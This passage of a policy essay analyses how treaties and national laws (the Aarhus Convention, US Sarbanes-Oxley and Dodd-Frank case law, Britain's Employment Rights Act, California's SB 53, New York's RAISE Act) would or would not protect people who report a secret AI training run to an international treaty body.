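The Torture Protocol has the broadest coverage. The Civil Law Convention protects only employees, so it would not cover a supplier's technician who noticed a hidden cluster. The Aarhus Convention protects everyone, but only while they exercise their rights in line with the Convention. An AI treaty that borrowed the Aarhus wording would also have to create a right to report, or an engineer who reported a violation would not be exercising any right under the treaty.

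A government could read "competent authorities" to mean only its own. The Torture Protocol avoids this problem by naming the international inspectors. The Maritime Labour Convention goes further in practice, because it makes reports to foreign officials routine. A sailor on a Panamanian ship can complain to an inspector in Rotterdam, who should keep the complaint confidential and can hold the ship in port until the owner corrects a serious breach. This is probably the nearest thing in current law to an ordinary, lawful cross-border report. Unfortunately, it depends on ships having to enter foreign ports, so it can't easily be extended to fixed sites such as data centres.

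The clauses also differ on reports that turn out to be wrong. Under the Torture Protocol, officials may not punish anyone for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false". This rule makes sense in a prison, where guards could otherwise call any complaint a lie and punish the prisoner for it. The same rule would suit an AI treaty less well, especially one that paid rewards. The maritime rules are a better model because they withdraw protection only from complaints that are manifestly vexatious or malicious.

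"Unjustified" is a risky word in such a clause, since a government will say that prosecuting someone for revealing secrets is justified. The official commentary on the Civil Law Convention gives dismissal, demotion and blocked promotion as examples of unjustified sanctions, according to the Vance Center's *Review of International Standards for Whistleblower Protection* (2024). These are all employer actions. The Council of Europe's separate Criminal Law Convention on Corruption does more to address physical danger. Its article 22 requires "effective and appropriate protection" for people who report corruption offences, which its commentary says may mean bodyguards or a new identity in some cases.

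Article 33 of the UN corruption convention imposes the weakest duty. It requires states only to consider protecting whistleblowers, so a state that does so and decides against it has complied. This matters for AI because the convention is the only one of the six treaties that both the United States and China have joined.

A treaty clause can forbid retaliation outright or require states to pass a law against it. The Torture Protocol forbids it outright, and a judge in a country that applies treaties directly could rely on the clause as written. The Civil Law Convention requires each state to provide protection "in its internal law", which is more useful in countries that don't apply treaties directly, such as Britain. An AI treaty would need both kinds of clause.

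### How the Aarhus committee reads article 3(8)

The Aarhus Convention has the most informative record because any member of the public can complain to its Compliance Committee, which consists of independent experts. *Are climate activists protected by the Aarhus Convention?* (Weber, 2022) found six cases in which the committee had examined article 3(8) in depth.

The committee finds a breach if four conditions hold: the person was exercising rights in conformity with the Convention; someone penalized, persecuted or harassed her; this happened because she exercised those rights; and the state has not fully made up for the harm. She needs only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer. The state then has to show that the harm was unrelated to her activity. This rule would help the engineer considerably if her employer dismissed her a week after her report and blamed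 poor performance.

The committee has also read "in any way" broadly. It found breaches when a Spanish mayor insulted campaigners in the media and when Lithuania's security service contacted opponents of a power line. Weber notes that it held that even one telephone call can be harassment. According to *Joint written submission* (Behlyarova and Forst, 2023), a paper for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the state's duty extends to the actions of courts, legislatures and private companies if it failed to take the necessary steps to stop them. The Convention also bars discrimination by citizenship or place of residence, so people across a border can use its rights.

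The state can still defend a harmful act as reasonable, proportionate and in pursuit of a legitimate purpose. A government that jailed the engineer would say it was protecting national security. The committee could then ask whether jail was proportionate, as the European Court of Human Rights does in whistleblower cases, but the outcome would be uncertain.

### Belarus

The committee considered two complaints about the treatment of campaigners against a nuclear power plant at Ostrovets in Belarus, near the Lithuanian border. In the first, made in 2009, campaigners complained of arrests, house searches and leaflets defaming them. The committee decided in 2011 that the evidence of harassment was too weak to support a finding. After a second complaint in 2014, it found in 2017 that Belarus had broken article 3(8) by, among other things, arresting three campaigners in July 2012.

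The remedies were mild. According to a presentation by Arnika, a Czech environmental group, the committee told Belarus to send the findings to senior police, security and court officials, train these services, and report back every year. Belarus had not carried out the recommendations by the time Weber wrote.

In 2021, during a wider crackdown that followed the disputed presidential election, the Belarusian authorities searched the home of Marina Dubina, the director of Ecohome, the group that had brought the cases. They also demanded the names and addresses of Ecohome's members, which the group refused to give. The committee warned Belarus to reconsider, but the Supreme Court dissolved Ecohome on 31 August.

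DeSmog's *Belarus Chastised for Persecuting Environmental Defenders* (2021) reports that the committee called this "a particularly flagrant case of non-compliance" because Belarus had silenced a group taking part in the committee's own follow-up. This finding is the most relevant one for an AI treaty because the committee treated punishing someone who has complained to the treaty body as worse than an ordinary breach.

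The member states met in Geneva that October. They had always decided by consensus, but Belarus rejected the findings, so they held the first vote in the Convention's history, according to Stop Persecution's *Belarus should stop persecuting environmental activists, UNECE countries insist* (2021). Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan sided with Belarus, and Moldova abstained. The majority gave Belarus until 1 December to restore Ecohome's registration or lose its special rights and privileges on 1 February 2022, according to Motolko.help's *Aarhus Convention*.

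Belarus did not restore Ecohome, and the suspension took effect. It was one of the toughest sanctions available, but Belarus lost very little. According to DeSmog, the country could no longer do things like chair a task force, but it kept its vote.

President Lukashenko then signed a decree to leave the Convention. BelTA, the state news agency, gave the reason as a "biased and discriminatory attitude and pressure" from the treaty's governing bodies in *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention*. Aurimas Saladžius, chair of the member states' meeting, replied that the bodies had been "fair and measured", according to BlueLink. Seven UN human rights experts said that countries unhappy with the committee's decisions should not withdraw, as UN News reported in *Belarus*. Belarus still gave notice on 26 July 2022, and its withdrawal took effect on 24 October, after the Convention's 90-day notice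 period, according to the United Nations' official notice, *Belarus* (2022).

Three years later the results were mixed, but mostly bad. Belarusian law still contained the rights to information, participation and justice, and in 2024 the government added some of the committee's findings on access to information to it, according to Arnika (2025). But people were too frightened to use those rights. No group with the expertise to help them remained in the country, and the authorities had declared most campaigners' materials extremist.

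An AI treaty could make leaving slower and less useful as a way to escape the duty to protect people who report. The European Convention on Human Rights requires six months' notice, and a state stays answerable for what it did before its exit took effect. An AI treaty could go further by requiring a state that leaves to keep protecting anyone who reported while it was a member. But the other members would have more to lose by pressing the engineer's case. If her country left, they would lose their inspections of its data centres as well as their influence over how it treated her.

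### The Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders

At the same 2021 meeting, the member states agreed by consensus to create a faster procedure. Stop Persecution says the Belarus case was the reason. In June 2022 the states elected Michel Forst, a former UN expert on human rights defenders, as Special Rapporteur.

Anyone can write to Forst without a lawyer and without first going through national courts. He can respond within days by writing to the government, asking for protective measures or making a public statement. He told Coiley (2026, *Who Protects Environmental Defenders?*) that he had received more than 115 complaints from 23 countries by September 2026.

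*New report* (Forst, 2025) gives the most detailed figures, which cover the first 95 complaints, up to 1 September 2025. About 55% alleged retaliatory or disproportionate criminal proceedings, 27% threats or attacks, and 20% abusive lawsuits meant to silence critics. In about 58% of cases, someone else filed the complaint on the victim's behalf. This suggests that a treaty body should accept complaints from relatives and organizations, since victims in jail may be unable to file their own.

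Forst sent letters of allegation to governments or others in 25 of the complaints, took immediate measures in six and made country visits that dealt with nine. He also sent letters confirming his concerns in five and issued public statements about four. These counts do not show how often a prosecution stopped or a threatened person became safer, so it is hard to say how well the procedure works.

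His first referral to the Compliance Committee concerns Britain. According to the barristers' chambers No5 (2026), it combines three letters, about the climate activist Daniel Shaw, a group of motorway protesters and a doctor named Hart. Shaw spent 113 days in custody before trial, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison over a planned road protest. Hart went to prison and faced disciplinary action that threatened his medical career.

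The British government replied that article 3(8) did not apply because the Convention contains no right to civil disobedience. Environment Links UK's *Statement on Environmental Defenders* (2025) points out that Britain, like the other members, had endorsed the committee's findings on Belarus, which applied the clause to people in a street procession. That precedent does not settle the British cases, because joining a procession is different from blocking a motorway. In February 2026 the committee had not yet finalized its procedure for such referrals.

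The dispute is over the phrase "in conformity with the provisions of this Convention", and whistleblowers would face the same problem. A government could say that an engineer who broke the secrets law was not reporting in conformity with the treaty. Weber gives the best answer, which is that the clause would mean nothing if a state could remove protection by making the conduct illegal. An AI treaty should say explicitly that a report to a listed recipient keeps its protection even if national law forbids the disclosure.

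The Rapporteur and the committee are also short of money because they depend on voluntary contributions. In *Aarhus Convention*, Martins (2026) writes that Forst has little support for country visits and that complaints to the committee can take years. She believes some governments are withholding funds to weaken the system. She may be right, but she offers no direct evidence, and bodies across the UN are having financial trouble. Compulsory dues would fix the shortage whatever its cause.

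### Reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN

The UN Secretary-General reports every year on people who suffer retaliation for cooperating with the organization on human rights. The 2023 report recorded threats and reprisals against about 220 people and 25 organizations in 40 countries over twelve months. It also noted that more people were refusing to cooperate or would do so only anonymously. The true number is probably much higher, because the UN hears little from people governments have frightened into silence and leaves out some cases to protect the victims.

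Publicity may achieve little, as the case of Cao Shunli shows. Cao was a Chinese activist who wanted citizens to have a say in China's reports to the UN. Officials stopped her at Beijing airport in September 2013 as she left for human rights training in Geneva, shortly before a UN review of China. She fell gravely ill in detention and died in March 2014. When activists tried to hold a minute's silence for her at the Human Rights Council that month, China blocked it.

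The Torture Protocol's inspectors can also leave. In October 2017 they suspended a visit to Rwanda, partly because they feared reprisals against people they had interviewed. Leaving protects future witnesses and embarrasses the government, but it also ends the inspection, which is what a cheating state would want from an AI inspectorate.

People who aren't protected by a specific treaty clause can rely on general human rights law. The UN Declaration on Human Rights Defenders recognizes a right to take findings and criticism to intergovernmental bodies, as Curran notes, but it is not binding. The UN's Human Rights Committee hears individual complaints only against states that have accepted that procedure, and neither the United States nor Britain has.

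### Arms control and the idea of citizen reporting

The main arms-control treaties do even less for individuals. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but an insider has no one to report to under the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff at a site only with government representatives present, who may object to questions. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection. The nuclear inspection system likewise leaves the protection of informants to their own governments.

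The Security Council tried a much stronger measure in Iraq. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 gave weapons inspectors the right to interview anyone in private and to take them and their families abroad to do so. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that inspectors had requested interviews with about 11 people in Baghdad. All had insisted on speaking at the Iraqi monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present. They may have had nothing to say, or had relatives who could not leave. They may also have feared the government, and a right to talk in private does little for people who think their government will find out anyway.

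*World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed general disarmament under a stronger United Nations. The plan would have required people who knew of a violation to report it to UN inspectors, and barred nations from penalizing them for doing so.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime project to build the atomic bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, developed the idea in the 1990s and called it "societal verification". Under a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, every member would have to pass a law making it the right and duty of its citizens to report violations to an international authority. A whistleblower would then be obeying her own country's law, so she would no longer have to choose between the treaty and her country. But a government planning to cheat could pass the law and still treat anyone who used it as a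 traitor. Rotblat therefore also relied on education and on scientists' loyalty to humanity, both of which take a long time to build.

The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention is a draft treaty that would protect people who report violations. Lawyers, scientists and doctors from several disarmament groups wrote it in 1997 and revised it in 2007, and Costa Rica circulated it at the UN. It would require people to report violations to the treaty's agency, even if national security laws or their employment contracts forbade it. No state could arrest or prosecute someone for a report made in good faith. A person in danger at home would have a right of asylum in any other member state.

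This draft comes closer to solving the engineer's problem than any clause in force, because it deals directly with the conflict between the treaty and the secrets law. The MIRI draft also bans prosecution and offers asylum, but it is less explicit that reporting overrides secrecy. However, the duty to report might discourage colleagues who had known about the run and kept quiet from coming forward later, because they would be in breach of it themselves.

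States never negotiated the Model Convention. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which does not protect people who report violations. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

The first international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has no article on whistleblowers either. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and requires states to give people a way to complain when an AI system has affected their rights. But states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and a government would describe a hidden training run as such an activity.

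### Would a state that punishes whistleblowers obey the clause?

One objection to all these clauses is that the states most likely to punish whistleblowers are the least likely to keep a promise not to. Belarus is an example. The clause did not save Ecohome, some of whose members fled abroad, and the government left the treaty rather than restore the organization.

The clause also gives other governments grounds to object to an arrest that the state would otherwise call an internal matter. Under the Aarhus Convention, one state can bring another's conduct before the Compliance Committee, as the human rights group ISHR explains. Article 3(8) made it possible for the convention's members to act against Belarus, but they did so more than four years after the committee first found a breach, and their sanction did Belarus little harm.

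States that value their membership may respond better to critical findings from the committee. The EU changed its Aarhus rules in 2021 after such findings, according to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg. But that case was about access to courts, and the British response to Forst suggests that even a state that intends to stay in the treaty will resist when the clause affects its criminal law.

The reply is stronger for an AI treaty than for an environmental one. A forbidden training run is hard to see from abroad, but the arrest of an engineer who has just written to the treaty body is much easier to notice, at least if someone outside the country knows she wrote. A government also has little reason to risk being noticed if an inspection would prove her report false. The treaty could therefore let members inspect a site whenever a state punishes someone who has reported on it. Members would not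 have to prove the violation first, and the state would have to weigh the arrest against an inspection. Since governments sometimes arrest real spies, an arrest should justify only an inspection.

This would work only if the accused state could not block the decision. The Aarhus members could suspend Belarus because they were allowed to vote once consensus failed. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could jail an engineer for reporting a violation and then veto the inspection.

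## How far national anti-retaliation laws reach abroad

Even if a treaty forbids retaliation, a whistleblower who loses her job usually needs a national law to get it back or be compensated. Most of these laws have geographic limits. If the engineer's American employer moved her to its Singapore office on a local contract, she could still report the forbidden run to the same American officials, but she would probably lose her American protection against dismissal.

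### The American presumption

American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The justifications for this presumption against extraterritoriality are that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind and that applying American law to events in another country can cause conflict with that country.

The modern test comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), people who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange tried to sue under an American securities-fraud law. The Court held that the law covered only shares listed on American exchanges and other domestic transactions. *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the reasoning as two steps, which a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, explains in *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2024), published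 by FindLaw:

1. Did Congress "affirmatively and unmistakably" apply the provision to conduct abroad? If so, a claim can proceed even if everything happened in another country. General words such as "no employer" are not enough.
2. If not, what is the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects? The claim can proceed only if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

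A whistleblower abroad has some chance at the second step, which depends on the focus of the anti-retaliation law. Someone in Tokyo who exposed a fraud on American investors would have a good claim if that focus were the fraud, but if it is the employment relationship, she needs a job based in the United States.

### Where the job is

Courts have mostly decided how far U.S. anti-retaliation laws reach abroad in cases under two financial statutes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission and entitles them to double back pay. Neither statute mentions AI treaties, though the engineer might use them if her company had hidden the run from its investors. Courts would probably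 interpret a new AI statute the same way if Congress did not specify its reach abroad.

Campbell (2006) issued the first appeals ruling on Sarbanes-Oxley's reach abroad, in *Carnero v. Boston Scientific Corporation*. Lynch (2014) ruled on Dodd-Frank's reach in *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG*. The table also includes *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board*, a 2022 appeal that the *Daramola* opinion discusses at length. The whistleblowers lost in all four cases.

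| Case | Where the person worked | Where the alleged wrong occurred | Where the alleged retaliation occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carnero* (2006) | Argentina and Brazil | Latin America | Argentina and Brazil |
| *Liu* (2014) | Outside the US, for a Chinese subsidiary | China, North Korea and Hong Kong | China or Germany |
| *Garvey* (2022) | Japan, then Hong Kong | Mostly outside the US, with effects on US markets | Hong Kong, allegedly directed from the US |
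| *Daramola* (2024) | Canada, remotely | Sales of software to US colleges | Canada, by a US supervisor |

Ruben Carnero managed Latin American business for two subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a medical equipment maker. He told supervisors at the American parent that the subsidiaries were inflating their sales, and then lost both jobs. He argued that fraud in a foreign subsidiary harms American investors as much as fraud at home. Judge Campbell thought the argument had "some force" but found no sign that Congress had considered protecting workers abroad.

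Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress made it a crime to retaliate against anyone who gives law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offence, and expressly applied that prohibition abroad. Campbell took this as evidence that Congress deliberately left such wording out of the employment provision. The criminal law could in principle protect an engineer anywhere in the world, but only if a prosecutor brought a case. Treaty inspectors are also probably not law enforcement officers under the statute.

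Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens, reported what he believed were improper payments to Chinese and North Korean officials for medical equipment contracts. He said that Siemens then reduced his authority, demoted him and fired him. The case's only link to the United States was that Siemens had shares listed in New York. Judge Gerard Lynch of the Second Circuit considered that far too little for the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation provision to apply.

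Tayo Daramola lost his retaliation claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act even though his job had many ties to the United States. He was a project manager in Montreal who had American supervisors, worked on projects for American customers and logged into servers in California. He reported suspected fraud to both the company and the SEC. The Ninth Circuit held that the law's focus is protecting employees from retaliation at work, so the claim depended on where the job was located. Daramola lived in Canada and worked for a Canadian subsidiary under a contract governed by Canadian law. The court rejected his argument about the servers because so many computer connections pass through the United States that accepting it would leave almost nothing of the presumption that federal statutes apply only within the country. His claim under California law also failed because California applies a similar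 presumption to its own statutes.

The judges in *Daramola* and *Garvey* left room for an exception where a worker abroad and the American parent are closely "intertwined". The most prominent person to benefit from a flexible reading of the law is Philip Smith, an American who ran anti-money-laundering compliance in South Korea for a subsidiary of the online retailer Coupang. He alleged that the company fired him for pressing it to disclose dealings with Iranian entities. In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington state let his claim proceed after weighing his citizenship, his contract, and where he and his supervisors were located, according to the National Law Review's *Washington Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss SOX Whistleblower Claim Despite Plaintiff Working Abroad* (2025). Smith said in his complaint that Californian law governed his contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coupang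 Sued for Firing Whistleblower Over Iranian Deals* (2023).

Six weeks later, another federal judge dismissed the claim of Jefferson, who had worked for an American company on an American military base in Germany. Proskauer's *DC District Court Dismisses SOX Whistleblower Retaliation Claim Where Plaintiff Was Employed Abroad* gives two reasons: he worked only in Germany, and he did not allege that American law governed his contract. An employee posted abroad would therefore be wise to ask for a contract under American law, though this might not be enough. Law360's *Smith v. Coupang Inc* reports that the two sides agreed to drop Smith's case in April 2026, so it is unlikely to settle the matter.

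### Rewards for people the law does not protect

The SEC pays whistleblowers abroad even when the anti-retaliation rules do not protect them. In September 2014, less than six weeks after Liu lost his appeal, it awarded between $30 million and $35 million to someone living outside the United States. In its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2014), the SEC reasoned that an award has enough of an American connection if the tip leads to a successful SEC action in the United States under American securities law, even if the informant is foreign and the misconduct took place entirely overseas.

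Lynch had made a similar distinction in Liu's case, writing that paying informants intrudes far less on another country's sovereignty than regulating how foreign companies treat foreign staff. The distinction makes legal sense but leaves the informant exposed. An informant abroad may be worth more to the SEC than one in New York and yet have less protection. According to the SEC's latest report, foreign elements can increase an award because violations abroad are harder to detect without an insider.

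In fiscal year 2021, the latest year with an available figure, about 20% of successful claimants were outside the United States, according to Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm. The SEC paid 108 people that year and received tips from 99 foreign countries, according to its *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives no foreign share of awards, but says that most of the roughly 27,000 tips were domestic and that Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China sent the most from abroad. Two individuals submitted about 12,000 of those tips, so the total is a poor measure of how many people are willing to report.

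A reward is a poor substitute for protection. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, and its awards fell to about $60 million for 48 people in fiscal 2025. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The SEC also reduced the 2014 award because the informant had waited too long to report. Reducing awards for delay could penalise someone abroad who waits until she has a new job, which may be the only protection she can arrange. The engineer would get nothing for exposing a treaty breach unless the company had also broken securities law, for example by misleading investors.

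Her best safeguard under the SEC programme is to report anonymously through a lawyer. The European Union's AI Office also relies on confidentiality. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that people outside the EU can use the reporting channel the office opened in November 2025, but they get no EU protection against retaliation. AIWI, which supports AI insiders and advised on the channel's policies, considers the confidentiality promises strong but says it can't verify them in practice.

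### The British test

Section 43B of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 also covers wrongdoing wherever it takes place and whichever country's law applies to it. An engineer in London could therefore report a forbidden run in another country, provided she chose a recipient the Act accepts.

The worker, however, needs a strong enough link to Britain. The Act sets no geographical limit on the right not to be unfairly dismissed, as the UK Supreme Court observed in *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012), so judges had to devise one. In the leading case, *Lawson v Serco* (2006), Stephen Lawson, a security officer on Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, resigned and claimed that a 64-hour week had endangered his health, according to Personnel Today. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because he did all his work abroad, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let it proceed.

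According to Old Square Chambers' *Lawson v Serco; Botham v Ministry of Defence; Crofts v Veta* (2006), a worker abroad may qualify for protection under British law if a British employer posted her there for a business carried on in Britain, or if she works in what is effectively a British enclave. Being British and recruited in Britain is not enough. CMS's *Working overseas* concludes that most ordinary expatriates fall outside the law.

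The same judgment covered a Mr Botham, who worked at British military bases in Germany. He won his case, whereas Jefferson, who worked on an American base there, lost. British judges consider all the links between the job and Britain, while most American judges treat the place of work as decisive. The British approach protects a few more people, but it makes it harder for an employee abroad to predict whether she is covered.

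The later case of *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* shows how the test applies to a whistleblower. A lawyer with a London firm reported that the head of its partner firm in Tanzania had admitted paying bribes. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that her link to Britain was strong enough because she lived or worked there part of the time, even though much of her work was in Tanzania. The court still blocked her whistleblowing claim because it ruled that a partner in the firm was not a "worker" under the Act, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2014.

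### Should protection follow the report?

In both countries, officials will accept information from almost anywhere, but the law mainly protects people whose jobs are at home. This limit is usually defended on grounds of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. Carnero asked for his job back, which would have required an American judge to order companies in Argentina and Brazil to re-employ an Argentine. Campbell quotes a Senate report's principle that no nation may impose its labour standards on another. Americans would presumably object if a Chinese agency ordered a company in California to rehire someone.

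Enforcement is also difficult. The US Labor Department has 60 days to investigate a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, and Congress gave it no powers to investigate abroad and no budget for interpreters. The host country may have its own remedy. Argentine law entitled employees dismissed without cause to benefits, and Carnero took the first step towards claiming them. But Boston Scientific and its subsidiary then sued him there for defamation. The court refused them a preliminary injunction because they had not shown that his allegations were false or that he had publicized them.

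These arguments are much weaker if American managers ordered the retaliation. An American court can make the parent company pay damages without giving orders to anyone abroad, and it can reach the parent's assets. Judges have still rejected such claims. Littler's *DOL Confirms SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Apply Extraterritorially* describes a man in Colombia who lost even though he had reported problems to an affiliate in Houston and blamed American executives for his dismissal. Carnero's objection that the limit shields a company's foreign operations from exposure also remains a good one. For example, an AI developer could put the staff who monitor its clusters in a foreign subsidiary and leave them without American protection.

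Congress has already reached a compromise in age discrimination law, which covers US citizens who work abroad for American companies or their subsidiaries, unless that would conflict with local law. An AI whistleblower statute could copy this rule and drop the citizenship requirement. An AI treaty could remove most of the comity objection, because its members could agree in advance that each may protect people who work for its companies on the others' territory. Investigators would still need the host government's help to collect evidence, and a hostile government could refuse.

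### A data labeller in Kenya or India

Many people who help build AI models work for outsourcing firms far from the companies that own the models. Suppose a man in Nairobi rates answers from an American company's unreleased models. He notices that one is far more capable than anything the company has declared, and he reports this to the treaty body. The American company complains to the outsourcing firm, which dismisses him.

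Sarbanes-Oxley would almost certainly not protect a worker hired in Kenya by a Kenyan firm with an American client. In *Hu v. PTC* (2019), the Labor Department's review board treated the employee's main workplace as the key factor, even if managers in the United States decided to retaliate, according to Proskauer. The Kenyan worker's case is also weaker than that of Daramola, who at least worked for a subsidiary of an American company. Dodd-Frank would require him to report to the SEC, and its protection would probably fail for the same reason. If the client were British, *Lawson* would be little help to him.

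Kenyan law is the best hope for a data labeller in Kenya who reports wrongdoing by an American client. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta there, although a contractor had employed them. A labeller in a similar position could try to sue the American client in Kenya, but he would still need a Kenyan rule that protected his report. India's Whistle Blowers Protection Act of 2014 deals with wrongdoing by public servants, so it would not cover a report about a private American company. An Indian labeller would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

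Even a good local statute might not cover the simplest form of retaliation, in which the American company ends its contract with the outsourcing firm. The labeller and his colleagues would all lose their work, even though no one had dismissed him for the report.

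## AI whistleblower laws and reports to foreign or international bodies

Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and Britain's Employment Rights Act all predate the modern AI industry. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that address AI more directly, and Congress is considering a bill on AI whistleblowers. Some of these measures would protect a person who warns of a danger even if nobody had broken a law. But none would clearly protect the engineer if she reported the hidden run to a foreign regulator or a treaty body, except for some reports to EU bodies.

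| Law | Recipients outside the company | What she may report | Would it cover a report to a treaty body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | "the Attorney General, a federal authority" | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | "a government or law enforcement agency" | Breaches of federal, state or local law | Probably not |
| New York, section 740 | Legislatures, courts, police, and other "federal, state, or local" bodies | Breaches of law; dangers to public health or safety | Almost certainly not |
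| US, S.1792 (a bill) | "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General"; "a regulatory or law enforcement agency"; Congress | Breaches of federal law; mishandled dangers; security lapses | Unclear, probably not |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | National "competent authorities"; EU bodies; sometimes the public | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | No |

### California

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. According to the text on FindLaw, a "covered employee" may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include foreign regulators or treaty bodies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Act does not define "federal authority" and that the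 phrase may not include members of Congress.

The engineer might not be a covered employee anyway, because the term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring people. Someone who traces faults in a computing cluster may not qualify, and contractors generally do not.

Her employer must also be a "frontier developer", which means it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The MIRI draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. A company could therefore break the treaty with a run about a hundredth the size of the SB 53 threshold, and SB 53 would not protect its employees if it had never begun a run above that threshold.

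Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Act excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so a company doing the run for the federal government could easily cite this in its defence.

The older section 1102.5 protects all employees, and it does not specify whose "government or law enforcement agency" may receive the report. The phrase could literally include a Canadian regulator, but a court would probably conclude that the legislature meant American agencies. This is because the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke federal, state or local law, which a foreign agency normally has no power to enforce. A treaty body fits the phrase even less well, because it belongs to no single government.

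Section 1102.5 also protects people who give information to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". If treaty inspectors had already opened an inquiry and questioned the engineer, she could argue that they were such a body. This is probably her best argument under California law, though she would still need to be reporting a breach of American law.

The company might have violated SB 53. The law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's statements to the state were misleading because they omitted the hidden model, any employee could report that to a state agency and still be protected.

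A report to the state Attorney General is therefore much safer for the engineer than one to a treaty body. The Attorney General does not answer to the federal officials who are hiding the run, and the federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to state officials. But LawAI warns that the state's external channels have no confidentiality requirements, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a large AI company, although the engineer could also sue for damages.

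### New York

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers current employees, former employees and contractors. It protects them when they report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. An engineer who reported a treaty breach on this ground would not have to prove that the breach violated American law.

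However, the report must go to a supervisor or a "public body". The definition lists Congress, state legislatures, elected local bodies, courts, law enforcement agencies, executive departments, and "any federal, state, or local regulatory, administrative, or public agency or authority". A lawyer could argue that the list is not exhaustive because it begins with "includes", but a judge would probably respond that every body listed is American.

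Before going to a public body, an employee must normally tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing, or that telling him would lead the company to destroy evidence. Suing over a report to an unlisted recipient is financially risky, since a court may order the employee to pay the employer's legal costs if her claim has no basis in law.

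The same section protects an employee who refuses to take part in a dangerous practice, whether or not she reports it. The engineer would therefore have a better case if the company dismissed her for refusing to work on the run than for telling inspectors about it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish their safety measures and report critical safety incidents to a new state office, usually within 72 hours.

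The section headings in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do not mention protection for employees. The National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation for reports to the developer or the Attorney General, apparently from an earlier version of the act. That ban would not have covered a report to a treaty body.

The Act gives insiders another place to report. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the new office. A secret training run alone does not qualify, because the definition requires an event such as someone being hurt or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

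In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, which accepts anonymous reports. The appeal was open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and named no company, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). James said her office could also pursue violations of some federal laws, including the main anti-hacking statute. In November she announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An engineer in another country could presumably use the portal, but the invitation does not extend section 740's protections to her job.

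### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792, in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

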